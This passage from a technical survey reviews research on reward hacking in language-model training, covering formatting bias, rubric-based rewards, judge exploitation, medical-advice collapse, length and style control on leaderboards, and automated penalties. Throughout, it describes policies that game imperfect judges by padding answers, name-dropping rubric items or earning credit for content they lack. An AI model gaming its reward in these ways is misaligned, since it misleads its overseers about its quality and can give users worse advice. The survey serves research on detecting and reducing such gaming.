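People also tended to prefer responses with bold type and lists, though less strongly than GPT-4 did. This evidence comes from ordinary comparisons, where the formatted answers may also have been better in other ways. Even in matched pairs, a preference for lists may be reasonable, since numbered steps make a repair manual easier to follow. But near-universal approval of bold type is hard to justify by its usefulness.

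The team then measured how little data it takes to create such a bias. They started with about 71,600 comparisons, removed the samples that contained the formatting, and added a few pairs in which the formatted version was labeled better. They trained a reward model on each mixture and recorded how often it preferred the formatted version.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold type | Prefers lists |
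|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The last row corresponds to roughly 500 pairs. Real preference data could easily contain that many by accident, as may have happened with jargon.

Policies trained on a biased reward model used more bold type and more lists. The effect was stronger when the policy kept writing new drafts for the reward model to score, as in PPO, than when it learned from one fixed set. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that adding formatting is easier than improving content. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also used more formatting when trained with a reward model that had no added pairs, so removing formatted examples from the data wasn't enough to prevent this.

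Deleting every comparison that contained formatting discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. Giving the reward model separate outputs for quality and formatting, as ODIN does for length, worked better. Its preferences for bold type and lists fell from about 90% to 50.5% and 53%, respectively, with little or no loss of accuracy on other comparisons. The team used the corrected model to rank existing systems but didn't train a policy with it.

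### Checking the constraints on a piece of writing

A reward for good writing can also undermine valid format. In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on 8,739 creative-writing requests, using two rewards. One came from a model trained on 200,000 human comparisons of writing. The other came from a language model that listed the constraints in each request, such as word limits and required phrases, and passed a draft only if it met all of them. The table gives two writing scores, then two instruction-following scores. WriteEval is the win rate against reference answers, as judged by Claude.

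| Reward | WritingBench | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.14 | 3.9% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Writing only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Constraints only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 6.4% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.6% | 79.0% | 86.7% |

The policy trained on writing alone reached the highest writing reward during training but became worse at following instructions. Its responses grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average, which makes it hard to stay within a word limit. How much its writing actually improved is somewhat uncertain, because the paper's text gives its WritingBench score as 6.35 instead of 7.05. Rewarding only the constraints improved instruction following but made the writing worse.

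In one example, a doctor asks for a reply to a patient's thank-you letter and specifies the exact opening and closing sentences. The writing-only model wrote a warm reply but left out the required opening. The model trained on the average included both sentences, but the text between them was formulaic.

RLMR combines the rewards differently. It subtracts enough points from every draft that violates a constraint to bring it below the group's average. For $n$ drafts with writing scores $r_i$, of which $k$ fail the check, the deduction is at least

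$$\delta = \frac{n\,r_{\max} + n\gamma - \sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the best score among the failing drafts and $\gamma$ is how far below the average that draft must end up. Part of RLMR's advantage comes from a separate change, which discards groups that offer little to learn from and draws new ones. Without that change it scored 7.34 on WritingBench and 77.8% on ComplexBench, still better than the simple average.

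Human judges were moderately positive about RLMR. On 200 requests, they preferred it to the writing-only model in 45.5% of comparisons and to the model trained on the average in 33.5%, and the rest were ties or losses. An exception in the automated results was a smaller Llama-based model, which did slightly worse on ComplexBench with RLMR than with the average.

### Format as points or as a condition

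A market report might score 9 out of 10 for writing but lack the required section on risks. A designer could add points for the section, for example by averaging the writing score of 0.9 with a format score of 1 for a valid format or 0 for an invalid one. The report would then get 0.45. If the designer instead made the section a condition for any reward, the report would get 0.

The effect on training depends on the other drafts in the group. In this invented example, only one of four drafts has the section. The last three columns give each draft's advantage, and the RLMR column uses $\gamma = 1$, which gives a deduction of 19 points.

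| Writing score | Section on risks | Added points | Condition | RLMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | missing | +0.21 | −0.58 | −0.10 |
| 7 | present | +1.55 | +1.73 | +1.66 |
| 3 | missing | −0.80 | −0.58 | −0.73 |
| 2 | missing | −0.96 | −0.58 | −0.83 |

If valid format only adds points to the score, the update reinforces the report that lacks the section, because that report still scores above the average of a mostly invalid group. Making valid format a condition for reward discourages that report, but it also treats the best invalid draft the same as the worst. RLMR discourages all three invalid drafts and keeps their order.

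Requiring valid format for any reward works badly when valid drafts are rare, because the policy learns nothing from a group in which every draft gets 0. If valid format added points instead, the policy could still learn from differences in the writing. RLMR has the same problem. Its formula divides by zero when every draft in a group fails, so Liao and colleagues discard these groups. It may therefore be better to start with added points and make valid format a requirement once most drafts pass.

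The format check also has to be reliable, because if valid format is required for any reward, a draft that fails the check by mistake loses its entire reward. A parser that rejects a good report over a missing blank line would train the policy to avoid whatever else was in that report. Xin and colleagues use a milder condition for a different purpose. They award points for length only when the format is valid, so that a malformed response can't earn points through its length. A well-formed wrong answer of the right length still gets the full reward.

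## Do checklists scored by a model close the gap?

A document can earn higher rewards for length, style and format without meeting its reader's needs any better. A rubric can list those needs directly. One rubric in *Rubrics as Rewards* covers a question about treating severe acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. It gives 5 points for recommending about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours and 3 points for showing the calculation.

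### Why rubrics looked promising

*Rubrics as Rewards* argues that reward models tend to overfit to length, formatting and annotators' biases, whereas anyone can read a rubric and see what earned the score. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and evaluated it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. The model scored 35.9% after training with rubrics, compared with 23.9% after training on a judge model's overall ratings from 1 to 10.

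Some of that advantage came from reference answers. The language model that wrote the rubrics was given a good answer to each question. Rubrics it wrote without those answers led to a score of 32.0%, about the same as the 31.7% from a judge that compared each answer directly with the reference. HealthBench also uses rubrics for scoring, so a model could do better on it by learning to satisfy rubrics. But rubric training also improved results on a multiple-choice science test, where learning to satisfy rubrics wouldn't help.

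*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) breaks each request into yes-or-no questions and uses the answers to choose pairs for DPO. This was the only method in the comparison that improved scores on all five benchmarks. Using a leading reward model improved some scores but made the policy worse at following precise format instructions. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes rubric rewards as less prone to over-optimisation than reward models.

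In the first checklist experiments, however, the model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so the team added to every checklist a requirement that the response address the request directly, without unnecessary material.

A rubric reward can fail because the judge credits an answer for something it doesn't contain. It can also fail because the rubric omits something important, in which case even a perfect judge would reward bad answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

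### When the judge credits what isn't there

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written rubrics. In each domain they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They then had the answers checked against the same rubrics by a panel of three more capable models from different companies, which were not used in training.

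Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit that the panel unanimously rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_i w_i N_i J_i}{\sum_i w_i N_i}$$

The sum runs over every criterion of every test prompt, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight. $N_i$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous check, and $J_i$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

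| Training judge | Domain | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39% → 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the new credit was for criteria the answers didn't meet, according to the panel. The true share may be higher, since a case isn't counted if even one panel member dissents.

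But the rate can also rise when the policy isn't learning to exploit anything. A judge that makes random mistakes will always credit some criteria that it rejected at the previous check. As real progress slows, these mistakes make up a larger share of the new credit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) avoids this by counting all the criteria that the training judge credits and a stronger judge rejects, whether the credit is old or new.

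The scores themselves are more convincing. In the medical run with the weak judge, the training reward kept rising, but the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. On HealthBench, which used different rubrics and a different grader, the score also rose and then fell, from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain (the paper says a quarter). With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and was still 0.316 at the end.

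A larger policy didn't solve the problem. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters did better according to the panel, but their exploitation rates rose by about 25 points too. A more accurate judge seems to help more. Across 12 pairings of judge and policy, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that policies fooled more accurate judges to a lesser degree, with a rank correlation of −0.69, though the 95% interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14.

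### How judges make these mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of the 53,447 wrong credits in a sentence, and a smaller model sorted the explanations. Three kinds of error turned up about equally often. Suppose a rubric for a market report requires it to name the three largest competitors and state each one's market share:

- In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted part of a compound criterion, as if the report named the competitors but gave no shares.
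- In 34.6%, it treated something implied as if the answer had stated it. The report might call one company "dominant", and the judge might take that as a statement of its share.
- In 29.4%, it matched the criterion too loosely, for example by accepting a general discussion of competition.

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect a general difficulty with checking rubrics rather than weaknesses specific to one model. Splitting compound criteria into simple ones should prevent some of the partial credits, but it also gives an additive reward more small items to count.

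### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Using three frontier models at every check is expensive, so the team also developed a diagnostic that needs no judge, the *self-internalization gap*. The policy writes ten answers to each prompt $x$ with the rubric $C$ included in its instructions. The team then measures how probable the policy finds each answer $y$ with and without the rubric in view:

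$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\big[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log probability per token. If an answer averages −1.5 with the rubric and −2.0 without it, the gap is −0.5. The average gap is normally negative because the rubric makes these answers easier to predict. As it approaches zero, what the policy writes without the rubric becomes more like what it writes with it.

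Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's reward was highest at or near the end of every run, so it did not indicate that training should stop earlier.

The diagnostic works because answers written with the rubric in view are a fairly stable standard. In medicine, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training with the weak judge, and even the untrained model scored 0.75. Without the rubric, the policy never scored above 0.38. But answers written with the rubric are good only by the rubric's standard, so the gap can't measure anything the rubric leaves out.

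### When the rubric leaves out what matters

To study omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues turned to the medical run with the strong judge. With the rubrics in hand, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, the same three models preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
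| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The instructions for this comparison may have exaggerated the difference. They told the judges to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. That's reasonable for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model. The preference for the untrained model was also much weaker on HealthBench prompts, where it won about 57% of the decided comparisons.

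Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics are imbalanced, and they used a language model to classify nearly 13,000 criteria. *Presence-based* criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. *Absence-based* criteria require it to avoid something, such as false statements or invented eligibility rules. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) compares the usual rubric reward to recall, because it measures how much of the desired content an answer contains and largely ignores anything else in it.

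During training, the share of presence-based criteria that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria they satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The team didn't train on rubrics with a different balance, so these correlational findings don't show that the imbalance caused the decline. Answers that met more presence-based criteria also contained more incorrect claims, but the share of claims that were incorrect was almost unrelated to how many of those criteria they met. The extra errors therefore seem to come mainly from making more claims.

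Adding more criteria that check for the absence of faults may not be enough. *Rubrics as Rewards* found that removing the pitfall criteria left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. The paper suggests that the machine-written pitfalls were too vague to penalise bad answers, because writing good pitfall criteria requires anticipating how the model will fail.

### Higher scores and worse medical advice

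*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the same reversal but attributes it mainly to adding up the criteria. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B for 300 steps, using GRPO and weighted sums of medical criteria from RubricHub, and repeated each run with three random seeds.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave the medical answers two scores. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation, the kind of rubric used as the reward in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used. These criteria cover whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

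For the 4B model, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, mostly in the first 50 training steps. The 8B model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained 4B model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the emergency referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

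The size of the fall depends heavily on the judge. Scores from a model in the same family as the training judge showed a loss of only 8.2 points in appropriateness for the same 4B answers, along with a much larger gain in coverage. Scores from a third model, GPT-5.6-luna, also fell sharply, from 33.7 to 14.4. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians almost as well as they agree with each other (balanced F1 of 0.62 against 0.65), so its scores deserve some weight, but no physicians read the answers in this experiment.

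### Editing answers to see what earns points

Before training, the researchers also tested the reward on the model's answers to 300 medical cases. They made one kind of edit at a time and measured the change in reward on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
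| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 |
| Add relevant detail that no criterion requires | +22.7 |

A paraphrase alone moves the reward by about a point, so the effects of deleting the advice and adding the needless test are too small to distinguish from noise. An answer that lost its key advice but gained the name of an item would therefore probably score about six points higher. Deleting the advice may have little effect because judges tend to infer a missing statement from the rest of the answer, a tendency Mahmoud and colleagues identified. The untrained model's advice may also have already failed its criterion, so that deleting it would not lower the reward.

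In the last row, real detail earned about three times as much reward as an empty mention, though it also added more text. The weighted sum therefore rewards useful material too, so the policy may learn more than name-dropping. But the sum keeps rewarding added material after the reader has what they need.

### Criteria that have to hold together

To stop easy criteria from making up for a missing decision, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a method called ProRubric, which divides the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of its criteria. If $q_i$ is 1 when the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, the score $g_k$ for group $k$ is the product of these values over the criteria in the group:

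$$g_k = \prod_{i \,\in\, \text{group } k} q_i$$

A single 0 makes the whole product 0. The total reward is then

$$R_{\text{grouped}} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_k W_k\, g_k$$

where $W_k$ is the combined weight of the criteria in group $k$ and $W$ is the weight of the whole rubric.

Suppose someone reports neck and stomach pain after a car accident, and a rubric has four criteria worth one point each, split into two groups. The first group requires the answer to recommend urgent care and explain why the pain could be serious. The second requires it to describe whiplash and use plain language. An answer that omits only the recommendation gets 0.75 from a weighted sum and 0.5 from the grouped reward.

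The difference in incentives is larger. Suppose the policy recommends urgent care in 10% of its answers and explains the danger in 90%, independently of each other. In a weighted sum, raising either rate by 10 percentage points adds 0.025 to the expected reward. In the grouped reward, the same increase adds $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.045$ for recommendations but only $0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.005$ for explanations, a ninefold difference.

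Each group also has a *failure clause*, a condition that removes all of the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. In the paper's version of the car-accident case, 32 criteria become four groups, and the group on emergencies fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. A policy can offset an ordinary deduction by adding more material, but it can't offset a failure clause this way. In the edit test, recommending an unnecessary high-risk test lowered the ProRubric reward by 5.8 points.

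In practice, a language model rewrites each group as a short paragraph that includes the failure clause, and the judge gives one verdict on the paragraph. The product in the formula describes what the judge should do, but no program calculates it.

### What restored appropriateness

The researchers compared ProRubric with other changes to the training of the 4B model. The table gives average scores and lengths for medical answers.

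| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, more weight on critical items | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
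| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

ProRubric raised appropriateness by 10.8 points over the weighted sum and also improved coverage. With the 8B model it reached 45.8, compared with 29.5 for the weighted sum. Both results are well below those of the untrained models. The paper's explanation is that the reward remains a sum across groups, so adding material still raises it, and the answers are more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

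ProRubric's answers were longer than those of the model trained with half the response limit and still scored almost 10 points higher, so length alone doesn't explain the collapse. But the half-limit model's answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this comparison doesn't show what would happen at the original length. The strong KL penalty brought back short, appropriate answers mostly by preventing the policy from learning. GPT-5.6-luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked the trained models in nearly the same order, so the choice of evaluation judge doesn't explain the collapse either.

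Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. This is the paper's best evidence that the weighted sum itself does harm, but it doesn't show that requiring every criterion in a group is the best alternative. Giving partial credit for each group worked about as well (36.3), and so did having the judge read the whole checklist and give one overall score. *Rubrics as Rewards* had already got its best results from a single overall score and warned that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle".

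Putting all the criteria in one group gave similar appropriateness but lower coverage. In about two thirds of the sets of eight answers, all eight then received the same reward, so those sets gave GRPO no training signal.

Another experiment also supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, asking the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose to 34.2 with the weighted sum, almost as much as from grouping, and to 43.1 with ProRubric. The researchers don't count this criterion as part of their method because it is so close to what the physicians' criteria test. But the result suggests that missing criteria and weighted sums both contribute to the problem. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) reach a similar view in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, based on experiments in chat, science and medicine.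 Some aspects of quality fell as the total rubric score rose, and they blame both the uneven coverage of those aspects and the absence of others.

The rubrics were good enough to select training examples. A model trained to imitate answers chosen by rubric score as the best of six scored 66.3 for appropriateness, above the untrained model. This resembles the earlier contrast between choosing the longest of 16 drafts and training a writer to write long ones, although the result of imitation also depends on who wrote the answers.

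### Why medicine collapsed and writing improved

The researchers also trained separate models for science, dialogue and writing. To compare the domains, they scored answers to 200 prompts in each on four general criteria, such as addressing the main request first and leaving out unhelpful material. Two judges also compared pairs of answers without a rubric. The last two columns give the share of decided comparisons that the untrained model won against the one trained with a weighted sum.

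| Domain | Appropriateness, weighted sum | Appropriateness, ProRubric | Untrained wins (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | Untrained wins (GPT-5.6-luna) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges almost always preferred the trained model on writing tasks. They also preferred it on dialogue tasks, though GPT-5.6-luna did so only narrowly. Training with additive rubrics therefore does not generally cause the collapse seen in the medical domain.

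The paper attributes most of the pattern to what each rubric rewards. Naming an item without discussing it earned 32% as much as adding real but unrequested detail in medicine and 13% as much in dialogue, but had no detectable benefit in writing or science. A science criterion might require the answer to derive a threshold energy from a conservation law, which the policy can't do just by mentioning the term. Science answers became less appropriate because the policy instead learned to add correct material that nobody had asked for.

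This also explains why the judges disagreed about science. The trained model's answers were more complete and less focused. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred them in 262 of 300 comparisons, although almost none of the answers it preferred passed when it checked them for unnecessary material. It evidently gave more weight to completeness than to brevity, and GPT-5.6-luna didn't. Readers could reasonably disagree in the same way, since a researcher surveying a field may want every method listed. On a test of research questions where breadth is the goal, ProRubric scored slightly lower than the weighted sum.

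The explanation doesn't work for writing. Adding unrequested detail to the untrained model's writing raised the reward by 18.9 points and made it much more likely to fail the test for unnecessary material, so by that explanation, we would expect a decline. The researchers suggest that trained writing models may integrate new material instead of appending it. But when they compared the two approaches using similar amounts of material, placement made little difference to the reward. Stories and essays may also simply have more use for the extra length. The untrained model also scored lowest in writing, at 38.9, so it had the most room to improve there. These causes are hard to separate because the domains differ in their rubrics as well as their tasks, with 7.5 criteria per question in science and 27 to 32 elsewhere.

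Of the four domains, writing is the closest to the essays and stories in *LongWriter-Zero*, so its result is the most encouraging for using rubrics to reward documents. The weighted sum raised the 4B model's WritingBench score from 49.2 to 64.6, and ProRubric raised it to 67.1. However, language models made all of these judgements, and in *Writing-Zero* the policy with the highest WritingBench score sometimes wrote gibberish.

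## What detects the gap during training, and what narrows it?

The training reward rises whether the documents improve or the policy only gets better at satisfying the proxy, so it can't reveal the gap between the proxy and document quality. Late in training, two science runs in *Rubric Dropout* had almost the same reward, 94.8% and 95.7%. On a separate set of questions, a stronger judge not used in training gave the first policy 50.4% and the second 57.4%.

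### What an independent measure needs

A useful check needs different criteria, a different judge and different prompts from those used in training. The same criteria would miss whatever the reward leaves out, and the same judge would repeat its mistakes. The same prompts would not show whether the policy had learned answers that suit only them.

The experiments in *Rubric Dropout* meet these conditions fairly well. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge. Every 20 steps, it and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, both scored the policy's answers to questions from HealthBench-Hard (medicine) or ResearchQA (science). The science training data was also built from ResearchQA, so the researchers removed the nearly half of test questions that occurred in training, leaving 368. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much, which is affordable every 20 steps but not for every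 draft.

In the medical run without a remedy, the two judges' scores rose together at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The change in the gap is more informative than its size, because a judge that always scores ten points too high produces a gap without any reward hacking, but a constant error can't make one curve fall while the other rises. This comparison can still mislead if the stronger judge's errors change with the policy, for example if it scores answers too low once they exceed a certain length.

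Some warning signs don't require a judge. Late in the science run, every answer reached the maximum length, and much of the text was repeated headers and placeholder lists. A program can track length, repetition and common opening words using very little compute. These counts don't measure quality, but a sudden change in them is a good reason to read some drafts.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

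An independent judge may also score longer answers higher, and then the check has the same fault as the reward. AlpacaEval, a widely used test of chat models, had this problem. It uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with baseline answers, also from GPT-4 Turbo. Its designers did not control for length at first because people showed a similar bias. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, it turned out that models could exploit the judge's bias in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

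Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices, in which the probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ is

$$\sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

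Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\theta$ is a model's general strength. The lengths of the two answers are $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$, and $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length matters less. The last term accounts for instructions that suit one model better than the other. The controlled win rate is the average probability over all instructions with the length term set to zero.

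Suppose a model is as strong as the baseline, its answers are one standard deviation longer, and $\phi$ is 1. The length term is then $\tanh 1 \approx 0.76$, and the model wins 68% of the comparisons. Without the length term, it wins 50%.

The correction worked well against simple requests for more or fewer words. Prompting GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or detailed moved its win rate against itself between 22.9% and 64.3% before correction, but only between 41.9% and 51.6% after. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with a p-value of 0.07, this improvement could be chance.

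Dubois and colleagues also found a way to cheat the corrected measure. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The bad answers were now all short, so the regression attributed the losses to their length. The correction therefore raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Restraining the length coefficient lowered it to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate. A designer who used the length-controlled win rate as a reward would be training on another proxy.

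### Style control on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group behind the site, extends the same idea to formatting. The usual ranking comes from a regression that gives each model a strength $\beta$. Style control adds features for length, headers, bold type and lists:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\right), \qquad z_k \propto \frac{a_k - b_k}{a_k + b_k}$$

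where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the amounts of feature $k$ in the two answers. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by a third on this scale, while answers of 500 and 520 differ by only 2%, before a final normalisation.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so most of the apparent effect of lists was due to longer answers. The correction moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place down to 18th, GPT-4o-mini from 6th down to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th up to 10th.

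The method is still in use. Arena, as the site is now called, publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* lists new models added in October 2026. AlpacaEval is more dated. Its judge and baseline are both GPT-4 Turbo, which is several generations old, so a high win rate is probably little evidence of a current model's quality. Newer models could fill both roles without any change to the regression.

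### What statistical control can't fix

These regressions use answers that models have already written, so they can't establish why people or judges preferred them. Working through a problem step by step makes an answer longer and often better. If such answers win, the regression attributes some of their success to length, and removing the length term also removes some credit for the reasoning. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and mentions randomised trials as a future remedy.

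A regression also corrects only for the features it includes. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji count and the answer's emotional tone, but Arena says this version is also observational. Jargon, vagueness and confident wording could all influence votes, and a count of headers doesn't measure them. If voters don't notice a false date, adjusting for length won't make their votes reflect it.

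In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) warn that benchmarks become easier to distort as the field relies on them more. A developer who trains on a leaderboard's votes can no longer use that leaderboard as an independent measure, even with style control.

Within one training run, the method is still useful for comparing a checkpoint with the starting model. If the raw win rate rises while the length-controlled win rate stays flat, the policy is probably winning more often by writing longer documents.

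### Writing new penalties during training

A harmful habit detected during training can be penalised as training continues. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) automates this with a method called Dynalize. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent drafts, each with its reward model score and a label showing whether it scored above or below its group's average. It looks for flaws in the above-average drafts, since the update already discourages the others, and describes any new flaw as a penalty that a judge can check on a single draft.

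A penalty needs evidence from drafts for at least two prompts, and another check rejects it if it duplicates an existing one. Each round adds at most one. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then checks every draft against the active penalties, and the draft's reward is

$$r = s - \lambda\,(h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_m)$$

where $s$ is the reward model's score for the draft and $m$ is the number of active penalties. The value of $h_j$ is 1 if the draft has flaw $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. With the team's setting of $\lambda = 0.5$, a draft with three flaws loses 1.5 points. A penalty expires when none of the sampled drafts triggers it.

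The team trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on counselling conversations and, separately, on short stories. The counselling reward model had learned from psychologists' preferences, and the story reward model from people's choices between stories. The outside measure for counselling was MindEval, in which the policy talks to a simulated patient and a judge rates the conversation from 1 to 6. The outside measure for stories was EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which is scored from 0 to 100.

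With the reward model alone, the counselling score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, while the reward kept rising. The story score fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8. With penalties, the final scores were 3.80 for counselling and 60.5 for stories. GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also judged both benchmarks, so it might have favoured drafts that avoided flaws it had named. Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the same counselling conversations, and both found at least as large an advantage for the penalties at the end of training. They didn't repeat this check for stories.

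### How "Okay" and "galactic" spread

Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The habits also spread to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. For stories, the share of reasoning texts that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

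One reply that starts with "Okay" does no harm, but the reward model scores each document separately, so it can't detect that thousands of others start the same way. GLM 5.2 could detect the loss of variety because it read many drafts together. Even with penalties in place, "Okay" spread in this way until one of the penalties explicitly covered it.

Baldo and colleagues tested whether the reward model would detect such repetition if its input included more of the conversation. They had the policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient, so the reward model's input included the policy's earlier replies. MindEval scores still rose and then fell.

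They also tried to repair the reward model. From drafts written during training, they built about 15,000 comparisons in which the better reply triggered no penalties and the worse one triggered at least one, and added these to the original 30,000 or so. A policy trained against the new reward model still got worse after an initial improvement, and most of its flaws were new. The old and new reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons (78.5% and 78.6%), so this test would not have predicted the new problems.

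Dynalize can react to a flaw only once the flaw is common enough to appear in a small sample. Over the whole run, GLM 5.2 read at most 1,280 of the 102,400 drafts. GLM 5.2 and the judge would both probably miss a false statement that needs an expert or a reference to detect. The penalties can also overlap despite the check for duplicates. Five of the 20 counselling penalties concern unrequested explanations of symptoms or techniques, so a draft could lose 0.5 points several times for one long explanation. That might discourage explanations a patient needs.

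### Hiding part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* changes the reward without looking for specific flaws. At every step, it leaves out a random part of each prompt's rubric, always keeping at least three criteria. If $m_k$ is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that doesn't, the reward is

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

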